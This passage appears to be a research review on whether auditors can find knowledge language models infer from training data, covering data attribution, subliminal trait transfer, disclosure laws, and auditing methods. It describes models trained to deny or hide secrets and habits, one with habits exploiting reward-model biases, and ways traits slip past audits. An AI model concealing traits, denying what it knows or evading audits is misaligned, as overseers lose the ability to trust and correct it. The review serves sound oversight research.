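Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the usual approach of scoring single documents against single answers favours documents that merely share words with the query. They replace the gradient for one answer with the gradient for a concept, a direction in the model's activations that stands for something like "evil". They also group documents with related content and add up the scores in each group.

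They tested this on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model behave badly in general. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the model became less "evil", and concept scores worked best on all four datasets. A faster approximation only checks how strongly the model's activations point along the concept's direction as it reads each example. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions.

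In these datasets, though, each harmful example was harmful on its own. A document that gives City 50337's distance from Santiago may not activate the concept of Paris when the original model reads it, so the version that needs less compute might miss it. The auditor also has to choose the concept beforehand.

Grammar more closely resembles implied facts. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena in small models trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they scored every training sentence by how much it supported the model's preference for grammatical test sentences over ungrammatical ones. They then excluded all sentences that directly contained the phenomenon and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training sentences.

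Retraining without these sentences reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary did. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, and the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result, because removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words reduced accuracy less. The influential sentences tended to share part of the phenomenon's structure.

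Attribution can therefore find evidence that only implies something, at least when that evidence is taken as a group. But Dai and colleagues knew which 15 phenomena they were looking for and had several hundred test sentences for each. The largest losses generally came from phenomena that the models had not learned well in the first place.

### How reliable are the scores?

Attribution is unreliable even for facts that documents state outright. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which the documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. In their own experiments with small models, highly ranked sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or construction in question.

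Some methods for tracing a fact to the training documents that taught it work less well when many documents carry the fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top. When they spread each fact over 50 differently worded documents instead of one, the recall of a popular method called TRAK fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and that of a more elaborate method, EK-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A plain search for matching words did well throughout, because each function had a distinctive name.

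Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. Methods average over a whole document although only a few of its tokens matter, and the usual gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the right token. At p = 0.99, a token that states the fact has a hundredth of the weight it would otherwise have. Correcting both problems raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. These corrections suit documents that state a fact in a few words. They may help less with a document that gives a distance to Santiago, where even the most important token carries hardly any information about Paris.

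Researchers can also test the scores by leaving an example out of training and checking whether the result matches. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for methods that follow the whole course of training. It measures agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Earlier methods assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one developers now use. With that corrected, the correlation was 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2, but only 0.28 to 0.67 for a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. It was lower when each training step changed the weights more. *Traceprop* (2026) reports almost no usable signal from any method when a small model was fine-tuned, with an adapter, on a task it could already partly do. The City 50337 experiment was similar, since GPT-3.5 already knew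 geography when researchers taught it about the city.

Reinforcement learning adds further difficulties. Its training data are the model's own attempts, called rollouts, and training reinforces the ones that earn high rewards. Nautiyal (*Which Rollout Taught It That?*, October 2026) planted a habit in a model with 1.5 billion weights by giving extra reward to some early rollouts that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model learned to produce the word when a prompt mentioned "frobnitz". In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts weakened the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect, which shows that the rewarded rollouts were a cause of the habit.

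The attribution methods found the training steps in which the model was learning a lot, but within that period they were no better than chance at picking out the rewarded rollouts. Overall, they picked out the responsible rollouts more than four times as often as chance, but Nautiyal got much the same result by ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without any reference to the habit. This control matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. When Nautiyal analysed single rollouts, the results varied from one run to the next, and even between new answers sampled from the same model. Gradients at the trigger word were more consistent, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a few tokens matter most. Nautiyal tested only one small model with one planted habit, but anyone using attribution to explain a model's behaviour should at least run the same control.

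### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through generated data that, unlike the documents discussed so far, has no visible connection with what the model learns. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model without that instruction, on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the result as a 48-percentage-point increase in how often the student named owls as its favourite animal. Teachers trained to behave badly also passed on that behaviour, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

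Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a trait in the same way. They wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase them. In one condition, they instructed the model to love a particular animal. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and removed any with words related to the animal. A different model then rechecked a sample and rejected about 2% of it.

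After fine-tuning on 10,000 of the paraphrases, GPT-4.1 nano chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. The effect was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been chance.

In a second test, the teachers paraphrased hostile sentences, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, and the gain for eagles was 12.8 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no clear effect. A reviewer who read this training set would, if anything, expect the model to dislike dolphins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrases also transferred a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B, and traces the transfer to a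 single vector in the student's activations.

### Why the student usually has to share the teacher's origins

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why, and Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a version that takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original by a small change Δ, and let J be the table that says how the model's outputs change when its weights do. On any input, the outputs of teacher and student then differ by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the square of this difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether that leads towards the teacher, we multiply it by Δ:

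ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers teachers whose weights have changed, so it doesn't apply directly to most of the animal experiments, where the teacher only had an extra instruction. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that the instruction shifts the teacher's numbers through accidental connections in its weights. A student with the same weights has the same connections, so training on the shifted numbers can lead it back to owls. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the connection between owls and numbers were meaningful, the noise should have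 weakened the transfer, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

Training data can sometimes pass on a trait even between models that don't share an original model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a method that selects existing data instead of generating new data. From 740,000 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, they picked the 25,000 that a small model favoured most strongly when told to be sycophantic. Training on this selection made several unrelated models more sycophantic as well. A reviewer would have seen only ordinary comparisons from a public dataset.

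### How robust is the effect?

Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter used in fine-tuning. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak at much lower or higher ranks, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

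The student also has to see the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, as it did in training. With an adapter of rank 32, students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in this share of their answers:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
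| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The original model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

The transfer may not be just an artifact of LoRA, though. Hu and colleagues trained only a model's token embeddings and found stronger transfer than with adapters. Adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt also produced transfer in Llama models that had shown almost none. These results suggest that the trait is in the data even when a student doesn't pick it up, and that the details of training determine whether it does. An overseer can't assume that a dataset is safe just because one student didn't pick up a trait from it.

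The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much more probable each of the 30 became for the student. In 75.3% of cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could make its student favour green. A test for only the teacher's trait might therefore miss the change in the student.

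### How it differs from inferring a fact

Subliminal learning and inductive out-of-context reasoning appear similar because in both, a model learns something that no document states. Hadley and Gultepe classify subliminal learning as a form of inductive out-of-context reasoning. Zhao and Zhong also describe weak statistical patterns that add up over many samples, as the coin flips do.

The City 50337 and owl examples differ in what a reader needs to know to find the hidden fact. The documents about City 50337 imply that it is Paris, and anyone who knows geography can check this. The answer doesn't depend on who wrote the documents or which model trains on them. Nothing in geography or zoology connects a list of numbers with owls. The numbers are evidence about owls only for a reader who knows how one particular model's numerical output shifts when the concept of owls is active in it.

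Such a reader can identify the trait from the data. Hu and colleagues proved that if the teacher samples its answers without any filtering, then with unlimited data no other system prompt explains the answers better than the one the teacher was given. The whole dataset points to "you love owls" much as the distances point to Paris, but interpreting the dataset requires the model itself, just as finding Paris from the distances requires a map.

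Knowledgeable people or other models could in principle audit training data for facts that a model might infer from it. But auditing the content is the wrong way to look for subliminal traits, for which the origin of the data matters more. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping track of which model generated each dataset and testing that model directly.

### Using a model to read the data

The proof also suggests a way to find the trait. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the system prompt that best explains the data. It starts with a soft prompt, adjustable vectors that replace the prompt's words, and trains these vectors on the dataset. It then prompts the same model to write out its system prompt in ordinary language. Because the first reply is often generic, the method builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best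 predict the data.

SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number sequences generated by teacher models that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of those prompts named the right animal. Seven other techniques for finding prompts never named it, though an earlier method that, like SALVE, has the model put a soft prompt into words did almost as well. SALVE often worked on datasets from which a student model had learned nothing. It could also recover sycophancy from the selected comparisons for almost every model. On randomly chosen comparisons, it almost always returned generic prompts.

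This uses verbalization for auditing. It restores part of the strong claim, because an overseer who reads the data with the model's help can see what that model would learn from them. But every dataset in these tests was built to carry a trait. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, and the recovered texts contain invented details, such as a dislike of carbohydrates included in a prompt about sycophancy. Nobody seems to have tried SALVE on something like the city documents, where the right prompt would be "City 50337 is Paris".

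Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for unknown traits in the changes to a model's weights. They have one teacher generate several datasets for different tasks, fine-tune a copy of the original model on each, and record the weight changes Δ₁, …, Δ_m. Skills should vary from task to task, while a trait of the teacher should show up in every change to about the same degree. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary around it, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

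S⁻¹Δ̄

Dividing by the variation suppresses directions on which the datasets disagree. The researchers then push the model far along the remaining direction and read what it writes. In their experiments, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so they describe it as a screening tool. It assumes that the trait is passed on consistently and isn't needed for any of the tasks. It also requires several training runs, which is far more work than inspecting the data.

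Madl's results give reason not to rely on any one check. In a toy network, comparing the student's first update with the teacher's change in weights predicted very well how much would transfer. In real language models, a preference for a single word could pass through the table that turns activations into scores for words, where related words carry it. Even when Madl excluded a company's name from what the student was trained to predict, the student's probability for it rose to 0.40 on average. Comparing weight changes did not detect transfer by this route, though a scan of the finished model for unusually probable words could catch it. A tendency to agree with users passed mostly through the rest of the network, at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it. Madl found no validated way to screen for any naturally occurring form of transfer before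 training.

### What developers have to disclose

Most people who might want to audit a model's training data can't see it. The EU's AI Act, one of two laws that now require some disclosure, makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must describe the types and approximate amount of data, name the main public datasets, and list the most heavily used web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content taken. They must also cover licensed data, data from users, synthetic data, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, largely so that copyright holders can enforce their rights.

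California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the kinds of data points and their approximate number, and when the developer collected them. Developers must also say whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, how they cleaned or modified it, and whether they used synthetic data.

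The summaries these laws require could not reveal inferred knowledge, and the laws were not meant to make them do so. A developer that had trained a model on the 25,225 city documents could comply by reporting a set of short generated texts about distances between places. That description would be accurate, but nobody could use it to identify the city as Paris. The summaries give only rough support even for the weak claim, because a list of web domains doesn't show whether a particular page was in the training data.

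Disclosure rules could be more useful against subliminal learning. Under the EU template, developers report which models generated their synthetic data, so an overseer might learn that a student and its teacher came from the same original model and decide to test the teacher. Under California's rules, developers report only whether they used synthetic data. Many now do, and the disclosure doesn't show where a trait might have come from.

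## Can overseers find inferred knowledge by questioning or examining the model?

Nobody could learn from a published data summary that City 50337 is Paris, but anyone with access to the fine-tuned model could ask it. A question costs almost nothing, and the auditor doesn't need to see the training data. A model's ability to state what it has inferred is therefore useful for oversight as well as worrying. But this kind of audit can fail in three ways:

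- **The auditor doesn't know what to ask.** Only someone who had heard of City 50337 would ask about it.
- **The model can't state what it uses.** One copy of GPT-3.5 computed 1.75x fairly well but wrote definitions such as 3.5x.
- **The model can state the knowledge but doesn't.** Its developer may have trained it to refuse or to deny knowing.

### Models that can report what training taught them

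Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report numbers that their training data only implied. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a condo. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character always chose the option with the higher total

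w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, and none of these documents stated a weight. A single choice shows only which of two totals was larger, so the models had to combine many choices to learn the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and used those choices to calculate how heavily the models weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The reported weights correlated with the calculated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models were not relying on common sense about condos. When the researchers trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations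 for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 for about 55%. An auditor would learn roughly what mattered to Macbeth, but not the exact weights. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found the answer by introspection. Fine-tuning on the choices may simply have made the models more likely to describe those choices correctly. The auditor would also need to know about Macbeth and the five attributes to ask these questions. If the model had learned to weigh a sixth attribute, the questions would not have revealed it.

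Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked Gemma 3 4B a more open question, what a new word meant. They had added the word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding. Each training prompt used the word to ask for a kind of answer, and the answers all shared one property, such as being a single sentence long or being wrong. For the word trained on wrong answers, the model said that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

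To test such a definition, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much the answers changed:

share of the gap closed = (score with the definition − original score) / (score of the training answers − original score)

Over seven properties, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap and the definitions closed 83%. The results varied considerably, and for a word that made the model overuse "like", the figures were 103% and 32%. Auditors can use this comparison to detect knowledge that a model uses but can't fully state, because the word then works much better than its definition. The 83% may overstate how well Gemma can define the words, because a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compiled the definitions from Gemma's answers to 12 questions and may have picked up on how Gemma wrote as well as what it said.

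Single-word synonyms worked much worse, and even the best one for each property closed only 39% of the gap on average. Many seem to describe the embedding the new word started from rather than what training added. For example, the researchers started some of the new words from the embedding of "single", and for one of these, which meant overusing "like", Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

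A synonym can also work for models but mislead people. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. In an informal trial with the word for single-sentence answers, one of the synonyms Gemma suggested was "lack", which probably wouldn't make an auditor think of brevity. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. Gemini's replies also became much shorter.

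### Asking about ordinary behaviour

In both of these studies, the models reported something that researchers had just trained into them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict how they ordinarily behave. They used nine evaluations and 12 models, counting three models twice because they ran them with and without written reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the real ones. The averages over all models and evaluations were:

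| What the models were shown | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself was nearly useless when it saw only a description. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. Seeing the exact questions helped, but a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about "capable AI agents in general". The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's own behaviour.

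If all models behaved alike, there would be no self-knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. The share was about 0.04 for which subjects a model finds hard, but up to about 0.97 for whether it follows a company's rules when it works as an agent. Even on the two evaluations of rule-following, models that saw the test materials predicted their own behaviour with correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22, though they saw just the opening of a long interaction, which makes prediction harder.

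The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who can't measure a behaviour directly would do better to ask about AI agents in general. The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data don't rule out a small improvement.

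### Why trained-in tendencies may be easier to report

Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in their training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. They also point out that a model's rate of giving in, measured over hundreds of conversations, is only the combined result of what the weights do in each one, and isn't represented in any single run of the network.

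Narrow fine-tuning that instills a habit, by contrast, often does little more than add one vector to the model's activations, as the experiments with steering vectors and rank-1 adapters showed. If the vector is there whenever the model runs, it can affect both the habit and what the model says about it. The preferences in the Macbeth experiment were more complicated, but each set belonged to a name that appeared in both the training documents and the questions. An ordinary tendency to give in to users has no such name and probably doesn't come from a single vector.

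City 50337 resembles the trained-in habits in this respect, since fine-tuning attached a familiar concept to a distinctive name. A fact that a model inferred during pretraining, from documents that shared no name, would be more like an ordinary tendency, so the success rates of fine-tuning experiments may not apply to it.

One result seems to contradict this explanation. Plunkett and colleagues also asked about the choices of 100 characters who had not appeared in training, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The models' reports matched their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, and at 0.71 and 0.70 after the training on correct reports. But the models were relying on their own ideas of what Valjean would like, and other models probably have similar ideas. Without random weights to rule it out, a sensible guess could also produce a match, so measuring how much of this is self-knowledge would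 require Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with other models.

Training models on measurements of their own past behaviour has worked less well. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models this way, the models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour covered in training but did not improve broadly on other kinds. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

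### Training a model to describe itself

An auditor who doesn't know what to ask needs a model that gives informative answers to very general questions. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that made every copy describe its habit when asked a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. An auditor can add this adapter to a new copy whose habits are unknown.

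The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models with concerning habits that other researchers had trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could question each model and make ten guesses about its habit. Its guesses included the right habit 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, a modest improvement. The adapter therefore helps both when the auditor has no specific question to ask and when the model withholds the answer.

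Another model had 52 habits that all served to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Without the adapter, it admitted to two of the habits across 100 answers to general questions. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 but never stated their shared purpose. The adapter also led models with other habits to confess falsely. In nearly 16% of their answers, they said they were hiding their abilities.

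The adapter was better at revealing recent changes than older ones. Models correctly described two habits added by fine-tuning in 22% and 26% of answers. These figures fell to 8% and 10% when the habits were already present in the model on which the researchers trained the adapter. Knowledge from pretraining would also be present from the start, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how often the adapter would reveal it.

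In these experiments, the researchers chose each habit and so knew the right answer. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines fine-tuned models for side effects that their developers may not have intended. The researchers collected 213 of these models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and gave them 1,523 prompts from safety tests. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. The researchers then compared the average scores with those of the original models to tell whether fine-tuning had made a model safer or riskier in each of 13 categories.

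They then trained adapters to make the models report these changes. The adapters also worked on fine-tuned models and safety categories that were not used in training. This is closer to a real audit, because a developer who fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations may not know that it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. But someone still has to choose the categories, and a fact like the identity of City 50337 would not belong to any of them.

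### Getting a model to say what it withholds

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment to City 50337 in which the model denies what it knows. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about health, lifestyle and similar subjects, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. No document stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the answers. The researchers used other documents to train the model to deny that it knew. They also mixed in ten times as many ordinary conversations to make the secret harder to spot in the model's activations.

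A smaller model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the gender. The best methods only required control over the text that the model was continuing. In one, the auditor began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish it. In another, the auditor had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With either method, the auditor guessed correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The denials were probably tied to the way the model normally starts its replies, and after an opening like "My secret is:", the truth is the easiest continuation.

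The researchers also examined the model's activations with a technique called the logit lens. It treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one, which gives a list of the words they make most likely. During some denials, the list contained words associated with the right gender. This helped the auditor, but less than writing the start of the model's reply did, because a model can refuse to answer without activating the secret.

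*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The paper's tests included the same gender-guessing models. Such a tool might help when a model uses knowledge that it can't state, because a different model states it. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on the activations of secret-keeping models can make it unable to detect particular concepts instead of better at reading them.

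All these methods were tested with help that a real auditor might not have. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor that the model knew the user's gender, which left only two possible answers. Their experiment shows how to get past a model's denial when the auditor already knows what it is denying. They also warn that secrets that emerge over several stages of training may be spread more widely through a network and harder to extract.

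Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied existing models rather than ones built for the experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to discuss these subjects or give false answers, but they occasionally answer truthfully, so they have evidently learned some of the facts. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 960 questions and kept 90 that a Qwen3 model tended to answer inaccurately. They used an uncensored model to compile over 1,500 true facts that belonged in the answers.

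Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered each question ten times, and a fact counted as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The model revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about subjects other than the censored ones, it revealed 73%. The examples didn't contain the additional facts, so the model must already have known them. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also made the model more truthful, but by a smaller amount, so part of the improvement may come from weakening the censorship rather than from encouraging honesty.

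Repeating a question can help because a model may state a fact in some answers and omit it in others. If the fact appears in 5% of answers, the chance that it appears at least once in ten independent answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But asking ten times also makes it more likely that at least one answer contains something made up.

Which methods work depends on the model. Having the model write the user's next message, which had exposed the gender secret well, made the Qwen models less honest. Prompts that included 16 truthful answers to other questions worked well, as did removing the usual chat format. The Qwen models were also good at spotting their own false statements when the researchers presented their answers as another model's, judging them almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. When the researchers instead asked for a confession, the smaller Qwen model confessed to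 errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. None of the methods removed all the false statements.

Casademunt and colleagues could recognize the truth because they had an uncensored model to compare with and because many documents state the facts in question. An auditor may have no such reference for a fact that a model has inferred. The auditor could then find it hard to tell a newly revealed fact from an invention without checking it independently.

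### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Auditors can also look for what has changed in a model without asking it anything. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the original model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score.
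3. List the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most.
4. Count how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in, and keep the most frequent ones.

The method can detect changes too small to affect what the model writes. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the changes are random, a given token should appear in about 23 of the lists (30,000 × 100/128,000). A word that fine-tuning has made slightly more likely everywhere could appear in thousands of lists, even if it never becomes likely enough for the model to write it.

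Kocher and colleagues tried this on the model with 52 habits. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, which matched habits such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the habits, even though the model had been trained to conceal them. Several forms of "AI" also ranked near the top, a possible clue to what the habits had in common. The tokens varied with the choice of text, and Spanish or multilingual passages brought up colour words, which matched a habit that applied only to answers in Spanish.

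This is the most useful of these methods for an auditor who doesn't know what to ask, because nobody had to think of chocolate beforehand. Training the model to deny its habits also does little to hide them, since the method doesn't rely on the model's answers. But the method produces a list of words, and "chocolate" alone doesn't reveal that the model links chocolate with earning a higher score. The researchers could match the words to habits because they had a list of all 52 habits. An auditor without that list would mainly use the words to decide what to ask next.

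An activation oracle can describe such a difference in words. In one test in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle received the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same harmless prompt. It correctly identified that one of the models had been trained on risky financial advice.

Comparing token scores probably would not expose an inferred fact. The words that reveal the 52 habits probably appeared in the training documents, so fine-tuning would have directly made them more likely. But the documents about City 50337 never gave "Paris" as the answer, so an auditor might find only that the model had become more likely to write about kilometres. Similarly, the vector that Wang and colleagues trained for Tokyo favoured words unrelated to the city.

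The comparison also requires the earlier version of the model. For knowledge from pretraining, the earlier version is either an untrained network or a copy saved partway through training. The differences between two saved copies would reflect everything the model had learned in between, not only the inferred fact.

### Can a model notice what it has learned?

Ideally, an auditor could ask a model something like "What have you worked out that nobody told you?" without needing to know the subject in advance. To answer, the model has to know something about its own knowledge, which it doesn't need in order to say that City 50337 is Paris. Research on introspection is therefore relevant.

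*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also have registered the state internally before reporting it, rather than just being pushed towards saying a particular word. Lindsey could test the last condition only indirectly.

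Lindsey created the internal state himself so that he would know the right answer in advance. For each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", he calculated a vector representing the concept and added it to the model's activations. He told the model in the prompt that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

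In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept affected the model's answer even though the model denied detecting it. Success was much rarer without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

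*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how this works in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. Noticing an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms in different layers. By default, some parts of the network promote the answer "no", and an injection can suppress them. A model becomes able to tell whether there was an injection when developers train it on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

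The study also suggests that models can notice more than they normally report. The researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. It then detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept is present. The model's answer should change that estimate as follows:

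| | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 100% | 47% |
| With the refusal direction removed | 90% | 28% |

A "no" from the original model gives almost no reassurance, and even the altered model's "no" leaves considerable doubt. A "yes" is much stronger evidence that something is there, but the altered model both detected the injection and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, so an auditor would often learn that there was something to find without being told correctly what it was.

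An injected concept is also easier to notice than an inferred fact in one respect. It disturbs a single conversation and is unrelated to the subject, so the model can detect that something doesn't fit. The link between City 50337 and Paris is part of the weights, and it should become active mainly when the city comes up, where it does fit. A model could become very good at detecting injected concepts and still be unable to tell which of its facts it had read and which it had inferred.
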